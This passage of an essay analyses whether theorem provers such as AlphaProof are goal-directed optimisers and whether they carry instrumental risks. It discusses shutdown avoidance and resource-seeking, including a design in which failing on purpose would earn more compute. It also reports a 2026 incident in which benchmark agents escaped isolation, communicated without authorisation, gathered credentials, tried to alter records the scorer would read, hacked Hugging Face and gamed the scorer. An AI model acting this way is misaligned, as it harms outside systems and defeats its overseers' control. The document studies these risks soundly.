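Another reader compared writing ten million bits in which no two neighbours differ with writing ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. The first task has only two solutions (all zeros or all ones), so solving it scores 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can do it. Yudkowsky replied that the task seems easy because a person sees the short program at once, and that it would be extremely hard for someone who could only submit guesses to a tester that reveals only whether each guess is correct. In his view, how impressive a solution looks to people is a separate and more complicated quantity.

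Proof search clearly counts as optimisation on this measure, since it hits a tiny target. Yudkowsky adds the condition that treating a system as an optimiser must improve one's predictions. AlphaProof meets this condition too, because an observer can expect it to prove an easy algebra problem without being able to guess its tactics.

### Reaching the target despite interference

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that moves towards a small set of target configurations from a much wider range of starting points, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds √2 by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the next steps correct it. Moving billiard balls are not an optimising system, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest.

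For AlphaProof, the system is the computer with the search program, Lean and a theorem, and the targets are the states in which its memory holds a complete proof. If someone deleted a branch of the search tree, the program could grow others. If someone made the estimate for one branch too pessimistic, the bonus for neglected tactics would eventually bring the search back to it. AlphaProof therefore meets the definition, but only for theorems it can prove. It showed no tendency to arrive at a proof on the 42% of past IMO problems it failed to solve with its largest compute budget.

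Flint also considers how easily a small change can give a system a new target. AlphaProof is very easy to redirect. Replacing a theorem with its negation changes a few characters in memory, and the same program then tries to prove the opposite result. However, AlphaProof is robust only to changes in the contents of its search tree, not to damage to its code or power supply. Similarly, the robot in Flint's example can cope with a displaced vase but not with small faults in its own circuits.

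The network alone resembles Flint's example of a face-recognition network, which is an AI system but not an optimising system. Training by gradient descent is an optimising system, within limits. Flint prefers to judge the whole system rather than look for the part that optimises, which he compares to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

### Trying many options or acting once

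*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that "optimiser" covers two different kinds of process. A selection process tries out options, gets feedback on each and outputs one, and only that output matters. A control process gets a single path through the world, as with a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly ten routes and keep the best. A chess program is a controller because it can't take back its moves, but it contains a selection process because it uses a search to choose them.

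AlphaProof is closer to pure selection than a chess program is, since it never has to commit to a tactic. Controllers that plan usually search within a model of the world, which may be wrong, while AlphaProof tries its tactics in Lean, the program that also checks the finished proof. But AlphaProof gets no feedback from the original problem.

Proof search still involves some control. Demski observes that a clever search has to decide which option to evaluate next, and that each evaluation irreversibly uses up computing time. AlphaProof can abandon a bad branch but can't recover the rounds it spent there. The network's task is also closer to control, because it proposes tactics without first trying them. The training process, by contrast, is selection among possible weights.

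Demski does not formally define selection or control, and suggests that they may be better understood as two ways to analyse a system than as two types of system.

### What if Lean worked differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. They illustrate this with a mouse that stands between two squares and chooses left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese with probability

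0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the figures swap. A mouse that learns of the change will start going left, so it is an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe will not change shape when the pipe gets wider, so it isn't one.

To apply the test to AlphaProof, suppose someone changed Lean so that a familiar tactic had a different effect. The hand-written search code runs each tactic and uses the result, so it would adapt by following different branches, but only among the tactics the network proposed. With its weights fixed, the network would keep proposing the same tactics in the same states. Kenton and colleagues likewise conclude that a trained policy alone is usually not an agent, but the system that includes its training is. Test-time reinforcement learning trains AlphaProof's network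 during the proof attempt, so the network could then adapt too.

The same test can show what a system is directed at. AlphaProof's choices change if Lean's rules change, but not if the jury meant something else by the problem and the Lean file stays the same. Its search is therefore directed at proving the formal statement, not at solving the intended problem.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this notion is weaker than some others. Ngo's (2020) definition also lists self-awareness, scale and flexibility among the features of a goal-directed system.

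### Predicting choices from a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes scoring a system by how well a supposed goal predicts its choices. For each level of success the system could reach, the method constructs the most random behaviour that reaches it. It then selects the behaviour that best predicts the system's actual choices, and the score is the improvement over a uniform guess. Because the method includes mediocre levels of success, a system can pursue a goal badly and still count as goal-directed.

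In the example with six tactics, a policy that always picks the right one scores log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits per step. Over ten steps this comes to 26 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's figure for blind choice. A policy that is right half the time and otherwise picks evenly at random from the other five scores 0.4 bits per step, and a uniformly random policy scores 0.

The score also depends on the goal used to predict the policy's choices. Suppose two of the six tactics lead to a proof, and the policy always picks the one with the shorter proof. The goal "finish the proof" doesn't distinguish between those two tactics, so the score is 1.6 bits. With the goal "finish in as few tactics as possible", the score rises to 2.6 bits.

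AlphaProof would probably score well on the measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* for either goal, but nobody appears to have checked. Unlike the test in *Discovering Agents*, this measure doesn't involve changing the environment to see whether the system adapts. A network with fixed weights can therefore score highly on this measure and still not count as an agent under the definition in *Discovering Agents*.

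### Do trained networks look ahead?

Whether AlphaProof's network is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense depends on what it computes before it proposes a tactic. The best evidence that a network can learn to look ahead comes from games.

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, without its tree search. They found that the network's internal activity at the squares of later moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of the current move. In positions where Leela saw a single best line, a probe (a small model trained to read information from another network's activity) identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

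This result is relevant to AlphaProof because Leela's network also developed alongside a hand-coded tree search, and learned look-ahead was evidently still useful. But a full search compares several lines, and evidence that Leela's network keeps track of one promising line doesn't establish that it does this.

The evidence from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, is stronger. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examines a network that learned the game without a hand-coded search algorithm. Using probes, the researchers could decode where the network planned to push each box. The plans formed over several rounds of internal computation, in a way that resembled a search working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers changed the network's activity to represent a different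 plan, its moves changed accordingly.

Later in 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues described part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. When a partial plan runs into an obstacle, the network erases the last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative. This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues mean by learned search.

No comparable study of a Lean prover's network seems to exist. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof came to need less tree search, which they attribute to strategies its network internalised during training. A network that had learned to look several tactics ahead would show the same change, but so would one that had become better at recognising familiar kinds of goal. AlphaProof's estimate of how many steps remain doesn't settle whether its network looks ahead either, since a mathematician can often tell that a proof will be long without knowing how it goes.

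Researchers with access to AlphaProof's network could run the same tests on it. They could check whether a probe can detect in its activations which tactic the proof will need two steps later, and whether changing that information changes the tactic the network proposes now.

### Revisions and chains of thought

Seed-Prover repeatedly drafts and revises proofs rather than searching a tree of single tactics, but it meets the definitions to much the same extent as AlphaProof's programmed search. The candidates are complete proofs, and the objective is explicit because Lean accepts or rejects each one. In Demski's terms this is selection, since only the accepted draft matters.

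The bits measure helps separate choosing among drafts from learning from their errors. Without revision, Seed-Prover needed 8,192 attempts at Problem 2 of the 2022 IMO. If that reflects the true odds, a correct draft is worth log₂ 8,192 = 13 bits. With revision it needed at most 256 drafts, which account for about 8 of those bits and would leave at least 5 to come from Lean's error messages and the model's own summaries. This is a rough estimate from a single problem.

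A language model that solves a problem entirely within its chain of thought is harder to classify. Its text may show it trying an approach, finding a flaw and going back, which looks like search. But no outside program scores the alternatives, and the text may leave out much of what determines the answer. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network would learn to search more easily if it could store intermediate results, which a chain of thought allows.

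Some evidence also suggests that language models plan internally. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhyme words before it began the second line of a couplet. When the researchers suppressed one of these words, the model wrote a line that ended in another. Choosing a rhyme is a much smaller task than planning a proof, though.

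Two of the other definitions suggest direct experiments. Researchers could apply Flint's definition by inserting a false step into a model's chain of thought to see whether the model recovers. They could apply Kenton and colleagues' definition by telling the model in its prompt that a rule has changed to see whether it adapts. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people adapt when they are told of such a change, and a language model might do so even with fixed weights.

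### The verdicts

| Definition | Written search | Network alone | Training process | Seed-Prover's revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues: internal search with an explicit objective | Yes | Unknown | Yes, over weights | Yes, over drafts |
| Filan: the internal algorithm must show it | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Yudkowsky: hits a small target | Yes, 10 of 26 bits if the network is right half the time | Yes, the other 16 bits | Yes | Yes |
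| Flint: reaches its target despite disturbance | Yes, for theorems within reach | No | Yes, within limits | Probably, for theorems within reach |
| Demski: selection or control | Mostly selection | Closer to control | Selection | Mostly selection |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapts if its actions have different effects | Yes, among the proposed tactics | No, while its weights are fixed | Yes | Probably, through Lean's error messages |
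| *Measuring Goal-Directedness*: a goal predicts its choices | Probably, but unmeasured | Probably, but unmeasured | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |

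## Does this kind of optimisation carry the risks that goal-directed AI is said to carry?

AlphaProof's search counts as optimisation under most definitions, but that alone doesn't make it dangerous. The usual worry is that a capable optimiser may seek resources and resist shutdown whatever its goal is, because both make almost any goal easier to reach.

Proving theorems is one of the standard examples of these risks. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) recall a scenario from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An agent that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware. AlphaProof has the same kind of goal as Minsky's agent, and more hardware would help it too, but the actions available to it are different.

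### Why a harmless goal might not be enough

Omohundro gave the argument its best-known form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He calls the tendencies "drives" because he expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

Omohundro's main example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot will rate any future in which someone unplugs it as bad and act to prevent it. His website, Self-Aware Systems (2013), adds that if the robot expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

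For similar reasons, the robot has reason to improve its own software, stop people from changing its goal and take over other computers. Omohundro (2009) said in *AGI-08 Talk* that he didn't care whether a system was made of neural networks or theorem provers, since the same pressures apply. But he assumed that the system acts in the world and can predict the effects of its actions to some extent.

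### Counting the goals that favour survival

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". Turner and colleagues formalised part of them. Their model, a Markov decision process, has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. They keep the states and actions fixed and ask which actions are best under most possible rewards.

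Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with nine exits, each leading to a different state where it can stay for good. If only the long-run average reward counts, the agent should choose whichever of these ten final states has the highest reward. If we assign ten different rewards to the states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the orders, so avoiding it is best in the other nine tenths.

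Most rewards favour avoiding shutdown because shutdown is only one of many possible outcomes, so this argument doesn't depend on the system having a will to live. In the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost ends the game, most possible rewards would favour avoiding the ghosts for the same reason.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over possible rewards. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a state from which the agent can settle in any of k places has

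power = k / (k + 1)

Shutdown has a power of 1/2, a state with two such places has 2/3, and the room with nine exits has 9/10.

The theorems give equal weight to every way of assigning rewards, whereas designers choose a reward for a purpose. They also describe optimal policies. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over.

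AlphaProof has an unusual reward of −1 for every tactic until the attempt ends, so an optimal policy ends the attempt as quickly as it can. Taken literally, this reward would favour shutdown, since an attempt that someone stops after one tactic returns −1, while a proof with ten tactics in a row returns −10. But the network has no tactic for stopping an attempt, and it can't learn to favour shutdown because training discards unsuccessful attempts.

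Power in this sense has an equivalent inside a proof, though it extends only to the goals in a Lean file. The most powerful proof state is one whose known facts contradict each other, because every goal follows from a contradiction. Searching for such states is therefore useful to a prover, and a proof by contradiction depends on reaching one.

### Each drive in AlphaProof's environment

| Drive | What a chess robot might do | Nearest equivalent in AlphaProof |
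|---|---|---|
| Protecting itself | Stop its owner from unplugging it | None, because proof steps don't affect whether the program keeps running |
| Acquiring resources | Take over other computers | Choosing tactics that do a lot of calculation |
| Improving itself | Rewrite its own code | None, because a separate program retrains the network |
| Preserving its goal | Resist reprogramming | None, because the search works on a statement or its negation as instructed |
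| Protecting its measure of success | Guard its count of wins, or simply raise the count if that is what it values | Finding a proof that the checker wrongly accepts |

Two rows have a real equivalent. One is the resource row, because the reward falls by 1 for each tactic, whether it runs for a millisecond or for as long as Lean allows. The reward therefore slightly favours tactics that pack a long calculation into one step. The network can pick up this preference by imitating the proofs that scored well, and needs no concept of a computer to do so. Hubert and colleagues limited the running time of each tactic, made Lean check its use of resources more often and capped the size of the numbers it would handle. They did this to keep training fast and stable, but the same limits stop a tactic from taking more than its share of computing power.

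The last row covers exploited proof checkers. Omohundro observes that a chess robot built to maximise its internal count of wins might increase the count without playing. He proposes defining the goal as what people actually want to happen in the world. For a prover, this would mean rewarding it for solving the intended problem, but no program can check whether it has. The prover is instead rewarded when Lean accepts its proof, so this risk remains even though the others are absent.

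The rows are empty because of the network's input as well as its actions. The proof state it receives contains no information about the machine, the remaining budget or the people running the experiment. Nobody knows whether AlphaProof's network has learned to plan internally, but even if it has, it is given nothing about its own situation to plan with.

Lean is also a general programming language, so code inside a tactic can do things other than build a proof, such as read a file. The human proofs AlphaProof learned from rarely contain such code, and a proof earns no extra reward for including it. Still, Lean doesn't guarantee complete isolation, so the machine that runs it has to provide that.

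### Does failure earn more computing power?

AlphaProof has one feature that looks like a motive for seeking resources. During its main training, each failure on a problem raised the search budget for the next attempt, so a system that valued computing power could get more by failing on purpose. The matchmaker chose unsolved problems only a tenth as often as new ones, but a problem at the maximum budget of 16,000 rounds still received 6.4 times as much search on average as a new one, which had a budget of 250. Test-time reinforcement learning has a similar feature, since AlphaProof keeps training for a target problem until it finds a proof.

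Training does not reward AlphaProof for doing this, because the return counts only the tactics in the current attempt, and a larger budget for the problem next time adds nothing to it. The network also gets no information about the budget or its record on the problem. Most importantly, it trains only on successes, so nothing it does in a failed attempt becomes more likely later.

A different design could create the incentive. Suppose a single episode covered many attempts at one theorem, the system could see its budget, and it earned a reward of 1 if it had a proof by the end. If the proof needed 10,000 rounds of search, the system would have to fail 24 times to get a large enough budget, because 250 × 1.17²⁴ is about 10,800. Failing quickly would then help it earn the reward, and training could teach it to do so even if nobody had designed it to seek computing power.

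### The case for little risk

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very capable AI could take the form of many services instead of one agent with lasting goals. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. AlphaProof fits this description well. It receives a statement, searches within a budget and returns a proof, a disproof or nothing.

Drexler also objects to the assumption that a system trained with rewards will seek rewards. In training, the reward is a signal that a program uses to adjust a network, and the finished network doesn't have to represent it. AlphaProof's policy, for example, learns to imitate the tactics in successful proofs and never receives the reward as an input.

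Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) breaks goal-directedness into six features, each a matter of degree. AlphaProof has two to a high degree, planning (it considers many sequences of actions) and consequentialism (it chooses between them by their results). It is also coherent, since the whole search works towards one proof. It is flexible only within Lean, where it can adapt to an unexpected proof state.

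The remaining features are self-awareness, meaning that a system understands it is part of the world and affects it, and scale, meaning that it considers effects far away or far in the future when it makes choices. AlphaProof shows no sign of either. Minsky's agent would need both, because it has to understand that the planet contains material for computers and that using this material would help finish a proof years later. On Ngo's account, a prover can therefore become much better at planning without coming any closer to Minsky's scenario.

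### The case for concern

Yudkowsky disputed this kind of reassurance in a written exchange with Ngo in 2021. Ngo had raised the possibility of systems that devise plans without carrying them out. Yudkowsky answered that most of the danger lies in the search for plans that work, whoever carries them out.

Suppose a program ranks a million plans for doubling a company's sales by their chance of success. The best plans will anticipate rivals and regulators, and some may deal with employees who would object if they understood what was going on. A thorough search finds ways around obstacles, including people who might interfere, even if the program doesn't want anything. In *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a later commentary on the debate, one speaker attributes the problem to "the actual raw difficulty of the search" and thinks people too often look for it in the AI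 that makes the decisions.

Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) illustrates this idea with a story. A user asks a language model with no goals of its own for a way to get a lot of paperclips. A very good answer turns out to be a program that calls the model repeatedly and acts on its replies. Once the user runs it, the program and the model together behave like an agent, although nobody set out to build one. The danger in the story comes from the search for a very effective answer, which in this case produces an agent.

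Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that even safe designs may not stay in use. A tool that only advises people is slower than an agent that acts directly, so competition favours the agent. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can learn which calculations to run and which information to collect.

### Where the two sides disagree about proofs

Whether Yudkowsky's argument applies to a prover depends on what counts as a plan. A Lean proof is a plan of sorts, and finding one can be extremely hard. But the search covers only steps that change a proof state, so no candidate involves dealing with a regulator or an employee. One participant in the discussion of the 2021 exchange made this point by distinguishing a task's difficulty from how closely it involves the real world. On that view, a safe system could probably settle the Riemann hypothesis, but starting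 a billion-dollar company probably requires a dangerous one.

The same distinction applies to chess. A program that searches only over moves can beat a grandmaster, but it cannot come up with a harmful plan such as blackmail. An adviser with the same goal of winning could find that plan if it searched over everything a player might do or say.

Yudkowsky replies that the work people most need from AI is not like chess. He doubts that a narrow system with many shallow tricks could outdo humans at AI safety research, and he thinks a system that could would be dangerous because of what such research demands. Ngo answers that a task may not require a more agent-like system to be done well, even if such a system would do it better. He also asks why the danger should begin at exactly the level of ability that makes AI useful, when it might begin only with tasks twice or ten times as hard. Neither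 has measurements to settle this, and AlphaProof's success can't settle it because they disagree about work outside mathematics.

Drexler answers Gwern that services can be fast and fully automatic without having lasting goals, and that people can combine them for larger tasks. Gwern can reply that the combination may become an agent once people stop checking every step.

The history of provers partly supports both of them. AlphaProof learns where to spend its computing time, one of the abilities that Gwern expects to make agents more intelligent, and it gained this ability without taking any action outside Lean. By 2026, however, the leading systems were mostly general language models, many of them with tools, as Gwern's argument about competition would predict. They spread because they solved more problems with less specialised engineering, which didn't require anyone to want a more autonomous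 prover.

### What a general model with tools changes

A language model that plans a proof, calls tools and works for hours can have the same goal as AlphaProof but may lack most of the features that make AlphaProof's search safe.

| AlphaProof | A general model with tools and long runs |
|---|---|
| Acts through proof steps in Lean | May run programs, search the web or send messages |
| Receives only the proof state | Knows about computers, companies and tests, and may read about how its work is scored |
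| Can return to any earlier state | May change something outside that nobody can restore |
| Has a search budget set by another program | May decide how long to continue and start further model calls |
| Leaves no notes for other attempts | May save files that a later run or another agent can use |
| Produces a proof that only Lean runs | May write code that other software runs automatically |
| Can disprove a false statement or run out of budget | May have no accepted way to report that a task is impossible |

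The right-hand column in effect lists what makes a search risky, and nothing in it requires the model to have a goal beyond finishing its task. A limited action set also protects against unintended goals, because even a badly trained network can do little if its output goes only to a proof checker.

Most provers fall somewhere between the columns. Two of Seed-Prover 1.5's tools, Lean and the Mathlib search, give it little contact with the outside world. The risk from the third, Python, depends on what the computer running it can access, so the same model could be safe on an isolated computer but unsafe on a company's network.

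### The Hugging Face incident

A test in July 2026 showed what can happen when agents searching for a passing score can reach real systems. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software in a specified way and return a hidden string, called a flag, as evidence. A program scored the results. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public models and were supposed to be isolated from the internet.

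According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these restrictions. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were involved.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They did the study for METR, which evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

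Many of these agents had tasks that couldn't be completed as specified. OpenAI says that the benchmark's 898 tasks include 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to understand the scorer, so that they could get their cheating past it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a general way to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Fortune (2026) had given a different explanation in July, reporting that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for ones that would let them pass the test.

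They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never made that check, so the whole effort did nothing for their scores.

OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, calling attempts to look them up online a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts overlap because OpenAI also describes agents that carried on because of their beliefs about the scorer. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason agents gave in their reasoning for joining the attack. Some gave other reasons, such as finding the solution to a particular task.

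METR's interpretation is based on about 1,300 detailed records, but the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". The agents' written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced them.

### Drives or habits?

Some of this behaviour resembles the drive to acquire resources for future use that Omohundro described. OpenAI reports that certain agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials because these might be useful to the group.

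There is less evidence of self-protection. Some agents ended their own runs, at the risk of failing their tasks, to gather information about the scorer for other agents. A chess robot of the kind Omohundro describes would do that only if its goal included the success of other robots. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, although they tried to alter records that they expected the scorer to read.

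Training offers a simpler explanation than a general drive for power. OpenAI found that one of the training runs for the main model involved had increasingly rewarded complex forms of cheating, such as looking for hidden files or evaluation code. The model had also learned to communicate in ways its developers hadn't authorised. When it was given an impossible task and a large reasoning budget, it did more of what had worked before. The theorems about optimal policies don't describe this behaviour well, because an optimal agent that knew how the scorer worked would have submitted its flag and stopped.

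The distinction may matter little to people affected by such an attack. Habits learned in training led agents with narrow tasks to show some of the behaviour that Omohundro predicted from rational planning.

### Why the incident does and doesn't apply to provers

The incident is not evidence that AlphaProof would attack anything. The agents were general models being tested on their hacking ability, and everything they did required actions that AlphaProof cannot take. They also reasoned at length about a scorer, but AlphaProof's network receives no description of one.

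The ExploitGym runs weaken the argument that a bounded task makes a system safe. Each run was designed to be close to one of Drexler's services, with a single task, a limit on its length and no lasting goal. The agents went beyond their tasks because the limits on their actions failed. People also contributed to that failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

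The comparison is closest for a prover built on a general model and scored automatically. Such a prover will regularly be given statements that are false or mistranslated, much like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. AlphaProof can disprove a false statement and get credit for it in training. An agent that gets credit only for proofs has no legitimate way to earn it on a false statement, and if training has taught it never to give up, it may look for flaws in the checker to exploit.

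Making the checker public and strict would remove one motive seen in July, since an agent wouldn't have to investigate how its work is scored. But a proof checker examines only the finished proof, so Lean's kernel would accept a valid proof that an agent had copied from somebody else's server.

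## How much can a prover with no aims beyond the proof do?

A system that only proves theorems could be safe and still do little about the problems that worry people most. Arbital's article *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, by Yudkowsky and others, makes this argument as a dialogue. An oracle here is an AI that only answers questions, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory is a standard list of axioms for mathematics.

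### Safe but useless?

In the dialogue, Alice proposes an oracle, and Bob objects that if its goals are wrong, it could use its answers to manipulate people. Alice then adds more and more restrictions, sealing the computer in a chamber on the Moon, telling it nothing about humans and limiting its answers to a few bits. Bob replies that even a choice between two policies could steer the world towards a hostile AI.

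In Alice's last design, people choose a theorem in advance and the AI sends a proof to a verifier. The verifier outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees this might work but says the system is now useless.

He gives his own field as the example. Once researchers at MIRI, an AI safety institute, know exactly which theorem they need, they usually soon find out whether it is true. Bob estimates that an oracle of this kind would have put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but MIRI's work only a week or a month. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well. Bob answers that this would give it many ways to influence the design of future AI.

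"Useless" here therefore means only that the oracle would not help avert a catastrophe from AI. Bob's evidence for this is an estimate about one institute's research.

A comment below the article suggests that people could combine one-bit answers to get a longer one. Suppose they want a 1,000-bit program that meets some formal requirement. They can ask whether a suitable program starts with 1, then ask about the next bit, and have the whole program after about 1,000 questions. This makes the oracle more useful but less safe, because it could influence which program they get by withholding some proofs. The method works only if people can state formally what the program should do.

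### Proving that a system is safe

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to make such statements about AI systems themselves. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings behave
- a safety specification, which defines what must or must not happen
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

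A capable prover could help to find these proofs. For example, suppose a program fills a tank that can hold 10 units of water. Once a minute, it reads the level, opens the valve if the level is below 8, and closes it otherwise. An open valve adds at most 1 unit a minute. If the level starts at 9 or less, the tank never overflows, because the valve is open only after a reading below 8, and one minute's flow then leaves the level below 9.

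Lean could check that proof easily. But if the sensor reads 3 units too low, the program keeps the valve open until the true level reaches 11, and the tank overflows. The theorem is still true, because it describes a tank with an accurate sensor.

Critics think most of the difficulty lies here. A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says the approach has only moved the difficulty "around a bit", since somebody must now show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. A commenter on the post replies that the physical laws governing everyday life are fully known, and that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify.

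The point about design is the stronger reply. Knowing the laws of particle physics doesn't provide a usable model of a hospital or a power grid, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as hard to build.

Specifications are still hard to write, even with language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that when models translate requirements into formal language, the results usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning. Verification based on these translations could give false assurance. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes that small, stable requirements, such as speed limits or the boundary of a robot's workspace, are easier to specify than the intent behind a new instruction.

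Many requirements in computer security are of the easier kind. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes proving that an AI agent can operate only within approved systems, or that a process can read only certain files. The world model in these proofs describes software, which people wrote and can rewrite to suit the proof. Few engineers have had the skills to write such proofs, and the paper expects coding agents to make them much cheaper.

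This partly answers Bob, because people can state these theorems in advance, don't know whether they hold, and have good reason to care. It doesn't meet his full standard, because a proof that one company's test environment has no way out would not stop another company from running an unsafe system.

### Research results and the people around them

Provers have also settled open questions in mathematics, where the theorem itself is the goal. The best-known case is Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) records its history. *Positivity and Negativity for h-Bases for n* (Van Doorn, Monticone and Nathanson, 2026) describes a result by Aristotle in additive number theory, the study of sums of whole numbers. Axios reports on AxiomProver's journal papers. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on hundreds of open questions, including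 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).

| Result | Who chose the question | Who stated it in Lean | Length of the run | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728 | Kevin Barreto, from a public list | Not reported, but forum users settled what it should mean | A day or two | Forum users, including Terence Tao |
| Additive number theory | Nathanson | Not reported | Not reported | The paper's authors, one of whom works for Harmonic |
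| AxiomProver's papers | Researchers | AxiomProver | About 24 hours in some cases, according to the company | Five journals, which Axios does not name |
| AlphaProof Nexus, 9 Erdős problems | Erdős and his collaborators | Contributors to a public collection | At most 3,000 episodes | Company experts, who checked the statements |
| AlphaProof Nexus, 44 OEIS conjectures | Google DeepMind, from the encyclopedia | Gemini | Not reported | Reviewers, who checked the statements and their novelty |

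The journals provide the most independent judgement in this table of whether the results are interesting, though the report that they accepted the papers comes from Axiom. Much of the interest in the Erdős results came from the problems themselves, because mathematicians already valued the list.

### Where the ideas came from

Problem 728 is about how large the gap a + b − n can be when a, b and n are whole numbers and a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!. With a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, the gap is 2 and the division works, because 720 divides 1,440. With a = 6, b = 4 and n = 8, the gap is again 2, but 17,280 does not divide 80,640. The theorem is that gaps of about any chosen multiple of log n occur infinitely often, even when a and b must both stay well below n.

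The proof sets n = 2m and b = m, so it needs a suitable m. For each prime p, adding m to itself in base p has to produce enough carries. The proof counts the values of m between M and 2M that fail for some prime and shows that they can't fill the range once M is large.

GPT-5.2 Pro, a general model from OpenAI, supplied the informal argument, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. Sothanaphan calls this the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by AI without human help. Since both systems contributed, the case doesn't show that Aristotle could have found the approach alone.

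Translating an argument into Lean can still require new ideas. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), the mathematicians gave Aristotle a proof drafted by ChatGPT. The draft wrongly assumed that a certain map sent different inputs to different outputs. Aristotle's proof used a different map that worked. The mathematicians learned of the error only afterwards and had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to see what had changed.

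The additive number theory result is better evidence of what Aristotle can do without another company's model. It concerns the postage stamp problem. With four stamps or fewer, worth 1 or 3 each, a sender can make every amount from 0 to 10, and no other pair of values covers a longer range starting from 0. Nathanson asked what happens if at least one of the allowed numbers must be negative. In the simplest case, the set has three numbers (0, 1 and 3 in the stamp example), and every amount is a sum of exactly h of them, with repeats allowed.

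| h | Best reach without negative numbers | Best reach with a negative number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | Less than 7 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | 18 | 18, for example with −2, 2 and 3 |

Aristotle proved that the negative number doesn't shorten the reach when h is even, except when h is 4, and that it always does when h is odd. Van Doorn and colleagues say that Aristotle discovered the proofs autonomously, but they don't say how many attempts it needed. Aristotle includes a language model that plans proofs in prose.

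AxiomProver's record is more mixed. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) credits it with solving Fel's conjecture, an open problem in algebra. But of the twelve publications that Axiom Math lists from August to October 2026, only one, on the Collatz conjecture, describes the system as developing a result autonomously, after people asked it to formalise and improve a recent theorem. In most of the others, AxiomProver formalised mathematicians' proofs, and several of the formal versions assume results from the published literature.

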